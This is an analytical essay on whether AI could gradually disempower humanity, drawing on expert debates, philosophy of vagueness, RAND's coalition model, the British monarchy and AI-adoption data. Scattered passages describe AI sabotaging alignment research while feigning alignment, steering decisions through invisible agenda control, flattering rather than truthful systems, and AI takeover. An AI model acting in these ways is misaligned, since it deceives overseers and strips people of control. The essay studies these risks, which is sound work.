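Davidson points out that even if AI wrote most of the books and made most of the films, people with money would still choose what to buy. He accepts that some products would exploit their weaknesses, as some apps already do. But he argues that people who fell for those products would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were doing well. He also accepts that AI could keep a harmful ideology going, but doubts that many wealthy people would want to buy it.

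Kulveit thought this relied too much on economics, which usually takes people's tastes as given. Culture forms those tastes, so whoever produces most of the culture can change what buyers want. He claimed that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing discussion on Twitter and even Elon Musk's opinions, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. He gave no evidence for this, but the general point is plausible, since people often pick up opinions from those with less money.

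Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. Duvenaud answered that people already produce clickbait for money, and that companies with many shareholders would compete to make the most effective clickbait. A shareholder might dislike what the company published and still keep the shares. So even if people own the AI systems, nobody may be choosing how those systems affect culture.

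Another participant was more hopeful. Even if 99% of AI-made content favoured giving power to AI, the 1% that favoured keeping people in charge might still win, because a modest budget could be enough to make content about as engaging as it can be. This is a guess about how much extra spending improves persuasion. Davidson conceded that ordinary economic competition could make people more willing to hand work to AI, even if they stayed rich. He thought the danger would depend on how well aligned the AI was.

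### Whom would a government's AI serve?

Davidson finds it especially hard to see how heads of state and of AI companies would lose control. He expects a few countries and companies to dominate, run by dozens of people. If developers had solved alignment, these leaders could have AI advisers that would tell them truthfully if they were heading for disaster. The leaders would also deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to respond. He suggests that if competition became ferocious anyway, they could shelter in a bunker and later take control of whatever their AI systems had won.

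Davidson accepts that everyone else might lose influence once governments no longer needed their work. Power could then collect in the hands of owners, executives and officials even if none of them had set out to seize it. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes such an outcome as the political disempowerment of almost all humans and ranks it among the world's most pressing problems. Davidson's criticism is therefore not very reassuring for people who would not hold that power.

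Kulveit rejects the idea that dozens of people control large states and companies. He thinks the person at the top often serves the institution, as British officials often act in the name of a monarch who does not direct them. He expects an institution's AI to serve the institution too. An AI system working for the US government could be loyal to the government as a whole, and officials might end up approving whatever it decided. Or it could be loyal to the president personally, which would turn the republic into a dictatorship. Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist this second outcome.

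Suppose a finance minister tells the treasury's AI to delay collecting a tax from a friend's company. An AI loyal to the minister would do it, while one loyal to the treasury would refuse because the law does not allow the delay. Most people would prefer the second system, but it might also refuse when the minister wanted to correct a real mistake. A safeguard against rule by one person can therefore make it harder for any one person to change course.

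Davidson asked why leaders would not foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Much depends on who has the authority to change the AI's instructions. If a president, a legislature and the courts must all agree to a change, they can still redirect the AI together. Kulveit's scenario then requires them to keep failing to agree or to stop wanting to redirect it.

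Leaders might fail to keep control because they ignore good advice. Duvenaud asked why leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers, and pointed to a list of examples by the researcher Steve Byrnes, who calls the pattern "conservation of wisdom". As described in a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the idea is that AI that satisfies foolish people's preferences will not make them wise. If a leader prefers not to question a cherished belief, an AI adviser that leaves the belief alone is doing what the leader wants, even if the leader ends up miserable or dead.

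Another participant in that discussion replied with Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with aligned AI could copy whatever strategy a misaligned AI might use to gain influence. Only people who refused to listen to their AI would lose influence. If just 1% of people listened, human control of the future might shrink a hundredfold without disappearing. Davidson granted that advisers might not give people enough warning of relative disempowerment, but he found it harder to believe that they would fail to warn people of imminent death.

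Leaders might also understand the warning and carry on anyway. One of the paper's authors suggested that someone could agree to let AI take over eventually in return for a hundred years of wealth and power. Each person who took such a deal would put pressure on the others, because anyone who wants influence later has to survive the competition now. The same author noted that even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the benefits. For example, two governments might both want to slow down but disagree about which should give up more computing power.

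### Could AI stay partly misaligned?

Some of the disagreement comes from what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks everyone could lose control even if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He agrees that the danger would go away if AI were aligned in a much stronger sense, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. But even if AI were aligned only in the weaker sense, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he now worries about AI that seeks power.

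He thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is partly misaligned, meaning that it does not try to seize power but still fails to serve people's interests in some lasting way. He then questions whether AI would stay like that. Developers could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, and the work could continue for years while people were gradually losing influence. Davidson expects this to push AI towards one of two extremes:

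- If the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, they help to build better-aligned systems, which do better research in turn. Misalignment keeps shrinking.
- If the systems are badly misaligned, they might sabotage the research and pretend to be aligned. This is the familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

AI systems could also fail without sabotaging anything. They might write alignment papers that reviewers rated highly but that did not solve the problem, without trying to hide the flaws. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this and try to fix it. He accepts that they might fail, because alignment could become harder as AI became more capable and its work more complicated. Even millions of researchers would not be enough if the problem grew faster than they could solve it.

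A solution might also exist but go unused. One of the paper's authors expects making AI safe to reduce its performance substantially. If an aligned system has to stop and check what its owner wants, a company using it could lose business to a rival whose AI does not. More research might reduce this performance loss, but Davidson's argument holds only if the loss becomes small enough for competing companies to accept, and nobody yet knows whether it would.

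### How everyone might lose control after all

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller firms adapting those companies' products, and several rival groups of countries. In this scenario, the AI systems do not seek power, but they spend part of the resources they handle on aims worthless to people. Businesses that use these systems still outcompete those that do not.

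People then adopt beliefs that make sense of what they are doing. They decide that it is fine for an AI system to make paperclips if it prefers to, or that they do not care what happens in 20 years. Many prefer AI that plays down the problem, so companies sell it to them, and developers stop offering AI that is truthful about certain topics. More cautious people tend to found fewer AI companies, or gradually change their beliefs to suit their work. In the end, nobody can compete without using AI that diverts more than 99% of the resources to its own aims.

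This scenario has hundreds of leaders, and they do not expect to die, so they have less reason to stop the process. They also cannot easily check whether other leaders are keeping their promises. One country's AI would have to inspect the other country's training data and code, but the other country will not let a foreign AI in until it has inspected that AI.

Davidson judged his story coherent but thought such a large cultural change unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die, and he expected people to live much longer. One reply was that old people usually lose most of their influence when they stop working, well before they die. Davidson also expected power to be concentrated in fewer hands than in his story, which would make agreement easier.

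Davidson then tried a version in which developers have solved alignment and know how to build truthful AI, but do not sell it because its answers embarrass them and customers prefer flattery. Eventually the companies deceive themselves too, and no AI system warns anyone of the catastrophe. The few people who still want the truth control less than 1% of the world's wealth. He found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still not a large threat. Companies would need AI to be truthful wherever customers could check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Their own employees would also have good reason to want truthful AI.

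Other people's estimates are hard to compare with Davidson's. One reader of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power at around 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover at about 10%. The 40% covers both rule by a few people and a loss of control by everyone, so that reader and Davidson could both be right if rule by a few made up nearly all of it.

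### Which assumptions lead to which outcome

| What AI does | Who owns or directs it | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably serves its owner or commander | A few people | Those few keep control and most other people lose influence |
| Reliably serves its owner | Most people own a share, and the state protects their property | Many people keep some influence without working |
| Serves an institution, whatever its head wants | Officials and executives, in name | Everyone could lose control if the people with joint authority over the AI do not use it |
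| Partly pursues aims of its own, without seeking power | People who must compete with one another | Everyone could lose control gradually if the misalignment lasts |
| Acts independently and keeps what it earns | Increasingly, AI systems themselves | People's share of the economy shrinks unless enough wealth returns to them, though they may live better |
| Seeks power | Anyone | AI could take over, whoever owned it before |

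A change in the law could move a society from one of these situations to another. A critic of Kulveit and colleagues listed a few features of today's world that make it look less likely that everyone will lose control, and expected them to last. A co-author replied that the most important of these assumptions was the one about AI rights, and expected it to begin to fail first. If governments let AI systems own property, the systems could keep what they earned, and people would no longer be the only owners of capital.

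## Can a catastrophe happen without a decisive moment?

If a parliament gave AI systems the right to own property, historians could argue about whether people lost control on the day the law passed. Most of the other changes described so far would not happen on a particular day. Companies would replace staff over many years, and officials would rely on AI advice a little more each month. A loss of control this gradual might not count as an existential catastrophe under one well-known definition.

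In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) wrote that any real existential catastrophe would have to be "the decisive moment of human history". He used "catastrophe" in what he took to be its usual sense, a single decisive event rather than several events that add up to something bad. Kasirzadeh quotes the remark as an example of the conventional view that an AI catastrophe would destroy humanity's prospects suddenly.

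Other passages in *The Precipice* suggest that Ord cared more about whether a catastrophe is permanent than how quickly it happens. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Ord explains that losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, in which humanity is extinct, civilisation has collapsed for good, or civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. None of these has to happen quickly. Ord also contrasts nuclear war, which could be sudden, with climate change, which he calls a gradual and continuous process.

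So a slow loss of control could meet Ord's definition if it became permanent, but it would meet his further condition only if it became permanent at a particular moment. There may be no identifiable moment when a good future becomes impossible, even if it is possible at the start and impossible at the end. Many ordinary changes have a clear start and a clear end without such a moment in between.

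### Where the turning point might be

The claim that a catastrophe has no decisive moment could mean any of the following:

- There is no sharp turning point. Day turns into night, but no particular second is the first second of night.
- There is a sharp turning point, but the people affected cannot see it.
- There is a sharp turning point, and people can identify it only afterwards. In December 2008, for example, the committee of economists that dates American recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007.

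Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a turning point that most people cannot see. In the example, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and people organise a resistance, hoping to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. The regime has AI powerful enough to keep it in charge forever, but only its inner circle knows this. Given what they know, everyone else might reasonably go on hoping until the end of history.

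If people eventually found out, the day they did might feel like the disaster. Greaves thinks it is more natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and that the discovery was only evidence of it. In her story an inner circle knows the truth all along, but a gradual loss of control might have no such circle, so possibly nobody would know.

A slow process can also have a real threshold. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which people make less effort to learn because AI gives them accurate answers. Their learning also maintains a community's shared general knowledge, and the model has a tipping point that depends on whether this knowledge stays above a critical level. Someone who measured it every year might see only a steady decline, with nothing unusual about the year it fell below that level. This is a theoretical result,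 and nobody has located such a threshold in a real community.

### The paradox of the heap

The sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap, illustrates how a change might have no sharp turning point. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap never seems to turn it into something else. But if that is always true, someone could remove the grains one at a time until only one was left, and it would still be a heap.

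The same reasoning applies to control. Suppose people control their society now, and delegating one more task to AI could never end that control. Then they would still be in control after delegating everything. The conclusion is absurd, so something must be wrong with the reasoning, but it is hard to name the task that makes the difference. Philosophers have several explanations:

- Timothy Williamson (1994), in *Vagueness*, argues that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, but that nobody can know what it is. On this view a gradual loss of control does have a decisive moment, and the moment is unknowable.
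- Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, starts from the many acceptable ways of making a word like "heap" precise. Each of them draws a line somewhere, so it is true that some grain makes the difference. But they draw it in different places, so it is not true of any particular grain.
- Joseph Goguen (1969), in *The Logic of Inexact Concepts*, allows statements to be partly true. If it takes 1,000 equal steps to go from full control to none, each step makes "people are in control" less true by a thousandth. Ignoring one step is nearly harmless, but ignoring all 1,000 is a serious mistake.
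- Delia Graff Fara (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, argues that the boundary depends on what we are comparing. When we look at two very similar piles side by side, we treat them alike, so the boundary is never where we are looking. People who compared each year only with the year before might never find the year in which they lost control.

Philosophers have not settled on one of these four accounts, but all of them allow a process to begin with people clearly in control and end with them clearly not in control, even if nobody can identify the step that changed it. The lack of an identifiable turning point is therefore no reason to think that a gradual catastrophe is impossible. People would also lose just as much whichever account is right.

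The point of no return is also vague, although it looks more precise than the loss of control. It depends on what people can still do, and that is a matter of degree. A country might be able to take work back from AI this year and suffer only a mild recession. In ten years, doing so might cause a famine, and in twenty, it might be possible only if everyone cooperated and had extraordinary luck. People could reasonably disagree about which of these still counts as being able to recover.

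One of the definitions that Greaves considers avoids the need for an exact moment. It compares the expected value of humanity's future at two times, meaning the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by how likely each one is. If we count immediate extinction as zero, an existential catastrophe happens between the two times when

(value at the start − value at the end) / value at the start > α

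where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that α might be 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable, since the concept itself is somewhat vague.

Suppose the expected value falls by 3% every year that people fail to change course. After n years it is 0.97ⁿ of what it was, so it has fallen by more than half after 23 years and by more than 90% after 76. If α is 50%, no single year is a catastrophe, but any period of 23 years during the decline is, so the definition gives no unique date.

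In this example, people must have had some real chance of changing course. If it had been certain from the start that they would not, the expected value would already have been low, and whatever made it certain would have been the decisive event. A gradual catastrophe in this sense is therefore one in which people repeatedly miss chances to recover.

### Why nobody may refuse the next step

Even if people knew roughly where a series of steps was leading, each of them might have a good reason to take the next one. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) described such a case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000 in steps so small that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. He may never turn the dial down, but once a week he may turn it up by one setting in exchange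 for $10,000. Every week it seems sensible to take the money. By the end he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to zero.

Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. This is hard because one more step will still look like a good bargain when he gets there. A government that decided in advance to keep humans in charge of all criminal trials would face the same difficulty, because someone could always point out that letting AI handle parking offences would make almost no difference.

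Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997) that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken and that ordinary standards of rational choice do not lead anyone into this trap. A simple calculation supports them. If the man would pay more than $10 million to undo all 1,000 steps, the average step harms him by more than the $10,000 he gets for it. Some steps must therefore leave him worse off, even if he cannot feel which ones. Likewise, a society that ended up much worse off after thousands of handovers must have made some that did more harm than good, though the reply doesn't help anyone identify them at the time.

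Quinn's man harms only himself, but when many people are choosing, each can benefit from a step while most of the harm falls on others. The economist Alfred Kahn (1966) called this problem "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was Ithaca, a fairly isolated city in New York State that lost its passenger trains. On most days travellers preferred to drive, fly or take a bus, so they bought few train tickets, and the railway stopped the service. But the train had been the one reliable way to travel in bad weather. Travellers might have been willing to pay to keep it, but they had only ever chosen how to make each trip, and nobody had asked them whether to keep the railway.

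A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI is in a similar position. It gets all the savings but only slightly reduces people's influence over the whole economy. Customers who choose the cheaper loan are also deciding only about that loan. Together, thousands of these decisions could produce an economy that few of the people involved would have chosen.

One reply to Kahn is that small decisions lead to this result only when nobody offers people the larger choice. Suppose 2,000 residents each valued having the train in reserve at $20 a year, and the service lost $30,000 a year. The railway could have covered its losses by selling each of them a $15 annual pass. Some would have refused in the hope that others would pay, but the city could have solved that by funding the train with a small tax instead. Societies often make the larger choice, for example when they protect parks from development.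 Making that choice about AI would be harder if it had to bind every competing country, because a country that voted to keep people in their jobs could still lose business to one that did not.

### A slow decline with a sudden end

Kasirzadeh gives the most detailed alternative to the usual picture of a sudden AI catastrophe. In her accumulative hypothesis, many different AI systems cause harms that weaken society before the final trigger. Each system affects only part of society at first, but the harms then spread and make one another worse. Society may partly recover at times, but it becomes more fragile overall. She compares this to climate change, where each emission looks minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

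She illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" in 2040, which begins with several problems that have been growing for years:

- AI assistants and fake videos have made it almost impossible to have a rational public debate.
- Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design more dangerous germs.
- Democracies have adopted mass surveillance much as authoritarian states did, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.
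- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for a basic income, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
- The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, with separate technology and rival digital currencies.

An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another to restore order. Hospitals and communication networks begin to fail, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

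This catastrophe takes many years to develop, but it still has a decisive moment. Survivors could name the day the power failed, and Kasirzadeh calls the attack the tipping point. So although her scenario shows that a catastrophe can have slow causes, it doesn't show that one can happen without a decisive moment.

It is less clear that the cyberattack settled the outcome. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack after a terrible few months. If society had become so fragile that some shock was almost bound to destroy it, the attack determined only when the collapse came, and the outcome depended on the earlier build-up of fragility, which has no obvious date. But if society could have recovered its strength in a few more quiet years, the timing of the attack did matter.

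Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

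Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, doesn't need a trigger. People's influence could decline while the electricity stayed on and the shops stayed full. This scenario therefore fits the idea of a catastrophe without a decisive moment better than the perfect storm does.

### Counting the groups that can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to describe this kind of decline using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the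 minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

They describe three ways in which AI could reduce people's ability to decide things together:

- Fewer people take part in decisions, because an organisation has automated their roles.
- AI systems become members of the groups that decide.
- AI systems control the agenda, meaning that they shape which options people get to choose between.

The following example is invented and does not come from RAND. A committee has five seats and decides by majority vote, so any three members who agree can decide the outcome. There are ten possible groups of three. AI systems then take over the seats one at a time.

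| Seats held by AI | Groups of three with only people | Mixed groups | Groups of three with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The number of human members falls steadily, by one each time, but the number of all-human groups falls much faster at first. The first AI member alone removes six of the ten. When AI holds two seats, people still have a majority, but they can decide without AI only if all three of them agree. When AI holds three, people always need at least one AI vote.

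This committee has a sharp turning point, the day AI takes the third seat. But a society makes decisions in many thousands of committees, boards and offices. If each reached its turning point on a different day, the share in which people could still decide alone would fall gradually, and society as a whole would have no single turning point.

The count also leaves out whose interests the AI members serve. An AI system that votes exactly as an absent human member would have wanted preserves some of that person's influence. But if all three AI systems serve the same company, people outside it have lost more influence than the table shows.

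An AI system that controls the agenda can make the vote nearly meaningless without changing any of these numbers. Suppose people hold all five seats on a committee that is choosing a site for a new hospital. An AI system narrows fifty possible sites to two and leaves out one that all five members would have preferred. They vote freely, and all ten groups of three are still entirely human, but they can't choose the site they would have preferred because none of them knows it was available. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes because it would be practically invisible.

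An AI system could sometimes control the result without hiding anything. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the 18th century that the preferences of a majority can go round in a circle. Suppose the five members are choosing between a hospital, a school and a road, and rank them as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Hospital | School | Road |
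| Two | School | Road | Hospital |
| One | Road | Hospital | School |

The hospital beats the school by 3 votes to 2, the school beats the road by 4 to 1, and the road beats the hospital by 3 to 2. If the committee votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. For example, if the first vote is between the hospital and the school, the hospital wins and then loses to the road. An AI system that only scheduled the votes could therefore determine the result, as long as everyone voted for what they preferred. This works only when preferences form a circle, and a committee that understood the problem could insist on setting the order itself.

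Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state for the decline, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They treat this state as the point of irreversibility and propose to measure how far a society is from it. Boudreaux gives several reasons why the state would be hard to leave, including that the AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back.

Having only one such coalition does not by itself show that people have lost control. If a committee of five people can act only when they all agree, its one minimal coalition is the whole committee, and every member has a veto. If the coalition is a single person, that person is an ordinary dictator. The end state is a loss of human control only if people have no effective place in the coalition. It may also come after the practical point of no return, since people might still belong to some of the groups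 that can decide but no longer know enough to use their position.

Boudreaux doubts that there would be a "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose control. His model fits that view because it defines where the decline would end but doesn't require any single step to be decisive. The model cannot show that the decline will happen, because that depends on how many decisions people delegate and whether they would notice in time.

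### How British monarchs lost their power

The British monarchy shows that people can keep their formal position while losing most of their power. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit pointed to the British tax authority, which is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. He traced it back through a chain of organisations that have collected customs since about the 13th century. At first the king had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money himself. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say over them. Duvenaud similarly asked Wiblin how kings who once owned everything and had absolute power became figureheads with very little freedom to act. The worry is that people could one day own the economy the way the king owns the tax authority, in name but with almost no say over it.

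A critic in the same discussion answered that kings did not lose their power subtly. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded. His son regained the throne but had to accept more restrictions. James II also defied Parliament, and his opponents replaced him with a king who agreed to give up most royal powers. Britain then lost its American colonies in a war, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. After that, in the critic's account, Parliament could politely ask for the remaining royal powers, and British kings wisely agreed. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries, after which the others surrendered peacefully, which is much closer to the usual story of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

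The critic is right that force mattered, but none of these events settled the question alone. Parliament abolished the monarchy in 1649 after executing Charles I, but it was back by 1660. The revolution of 1688 established that Parliament could replace a king, but monarchs continued to choose ministers and influence policy. The last monarch to block a bill passed by Parliament was Queen Anne in 1708, and the last to dismiss a government was William IV in 1834. A historian could reasonably choose any of these dates as the turning point, or say that there wasn't one.

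The same critic also suggested a less dramatic cause, similar to the argument about AI and culture. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too, and kings and aristocrats read their books. Voltaire's readers, for example, included the French court. Some rulers came to believe they should have less power and gave some up before anyone forced them to. The critic thought this mattered less than the threat of revolution, but that similar influence would be a real danger if AI systems became the most engaging writers.

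Another participant thought the monarch's role had changed. Medieval kings claimed complete power but depended on wealthy landowners, who accepted the crown because it gave them a way to settle their disputes. When later kings tried to use the power they had always claimed, that reason for having a king disappeared. On this account, the throne was less powerful than it looked even before anyone fought over it.

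The monarchy therefore only partly supports the idea of losing control gradually. It shows that the people nominally in charge can lose nearly all their power while the ceremonies, titles and official names stay the same, and that this can take centuries, with no agreed turning point. It doesn't show that this can happen without conflict. Kings also lost their power to people who wanted it, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power through competition even if no AI system was trying to take it.

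## Would it take decades, or would something faster come first?

The British monarchy took centuries to lose its power, but estimates of how long people might take to lose theirs to AI range from a few years to many decades. The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. AI can improve quickly while organisations are slow to adopt it, and an organisation can use AI for years before depending on it.

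Software that reads X-rays might match a radiologist in tests this year, but a hospital might not start using it for another three years, after a trial and disputes about insurance. For a while afterwards, the hospital's radiologists could take over again within a day if the software failed. Once the hospital has stopped hiring and training radiologists, going back would take many years. Radiologists would lose most of their bargaining power at this last stage, so we can't predict when people will lose influence just from a forecast of when AI will match them.

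### How fast is AI improving?

A widely used measure of AI progress, from the research organisation METR, is how long a task can be, in human working time, for an AI system to complete it half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI systems released since 2019. The best system of early 2025 reached a little under an hour, and the length had doubled about every seven months. Five more years at that rate would turn one hour into about 380, or more than two months of full-time work.

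Few employers would let a worker who failed half the time go unsupervised. When METR's researchers required success four times out of five, the best system's limit fell to about 15 minutes. The tasks also had clear instructions and usually a result that a computer could check, unlike much office work. Most of them take less than a day, so they cannot precisely measure newer systems that complete nearly all of them. The trend is good evidence that AI is getting better at well-defined computer work within years rather than decades, but much weaker evidence about when AI could run a company.

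### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

London and New York had electricity generating stations by 1881, according to the History News Network. Yet in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's paper, puts the halfway point about two decades later and the main effect on productivity in the early 1920s. David used this history to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity.

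The delay came largely from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with several floors of machines arranged around it and driven by belts that all ran at the same speed. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, but this often meant building a new factory while the old one still made money.

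In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also expect AI to spread slowly, and its transformative effects to arrive "on the timescale of decades". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which may be long after developers build it. That gives companies, governments and individuals many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves.

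If AI changes society slowly, people would have more time to respond to gradual disempowerment, but they might not use it. AI would change society partly through people's decisions to delegate to it, which are the decisions that worry Kulveit and colleagues. Such decisions can be hard to reverse even when change is slow. Electrification was slow, but factory owners who had rebuilt around electric motors could not easily go back to steam.

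There are also reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. A firm that already has computers can start using AI by paying for a subscription, and AI can help redesign the firm's work around it, which an electric motor could not do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Adoption could start slowly whether it stays slow or later speeds up, so the first few years can't show which will happen.

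### How many firms use AI?

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share saying yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If it kept rising by the same number of points each year, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029.

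That would be much faster than electrification. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that only 3.7% of firms said they used AI when the survey first asked in September 2023. AI would therefore have gone from under 5% to half of firms in about six years, compared with roughly two decades for electric power in factories. But the comparison overstates how fast AI is spreading, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI once in two weeks, while factories with electric motors ran them all day.

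The Census Bureau has also changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. It then asked about any business function, and about 18% said yes. In October 2026 it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In the next results, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new name caused this. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, the latest in Kent Applied's table, 25.0% said yes.

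Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison calculated that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI over the six surveys to early October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. The gap between large and small firms may last. According to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026), the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projects that large firms will still be nearly 80% more likely than the average firm to use AI in 2030.

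Other counts are much higher. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, based on data from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Many of these firms may have adopted AI without reorganizing their work around it, like the factories that bought an electric motor but kept the belts.

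Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own use of AI over the next few months. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to be using it within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption by the end of June matched this. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using it within six months. By the autumn about 25% were, slightly more than forecast. *Firm Data on AI* found that executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. If that forecast is right, most firms will still need nearly all their staff in 2029.

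None of these surveys measures dependence directly. A small shop might truthfully say that it does not use AI, even though the companies that handle its payroll, deliveries and card payments could not operate without AI. Another firm might use AI every day to draft emails but barely notice if the AI stopped working.

### Would the last human tasks hold everything back?

Even if every firm adopted AI, some tasks might be hard to automate and limit the gains from automating the rest. An AI system might design a bridge in an hour, but traffic can't cross it until someone has inspected the ground and poured the concrete. Economists call such tasks weak links, and *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of economic growth around them.

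In their model every task is essential, so unlimited amounts of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose all tasks matter equally, machines do a fraction f of them in unlimited quantities, and people do the rest exactly as before. For one moderate assumption about how far tasks can replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of ½), total output becomes

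1 / (1 − f)

times what it was. Automating half the tasks only doubles output. Automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Most of the growth comes near the end, when machines take over the last few tasks.

Jones and Tonetti used American data since 1950 to estimate how fast machines take over tasks, then simulated the future. Automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060.

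These results come from a preliminary draft, and its authors warn that the numbers may change. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in the past, a method they call "heroic". Critics mostly dispute the draft's estimate of how long people will remain necessary. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in the draft's fastest scenario is 13% a year by 2040, and predicts at least 30% because its author expects earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces the wider disagreement to how much these bottlenecks would slow growth.

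Weak links would slow growth, and they would also protect human influence. As long as the economy needs people for some essential tasks, those people can exert influence by refusing to do them. However, this protects people who can do those tasks much more than it protects everyone else. If electricians were the last workers anyone needed, their strike would be devastating, but accountants would achieve nothing by striking. The protection could also disappear quickly once AI can do the last essential tasks, much as wages in some models rise for years before they collapse.

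Weak links might even make a sudden disaster more likely. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that damaging one essential link can be very costly, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. An attacker needs to break only one link, while strong growth requires nearly all of them to work without people.

### Why some people expect it within ten or twenty years

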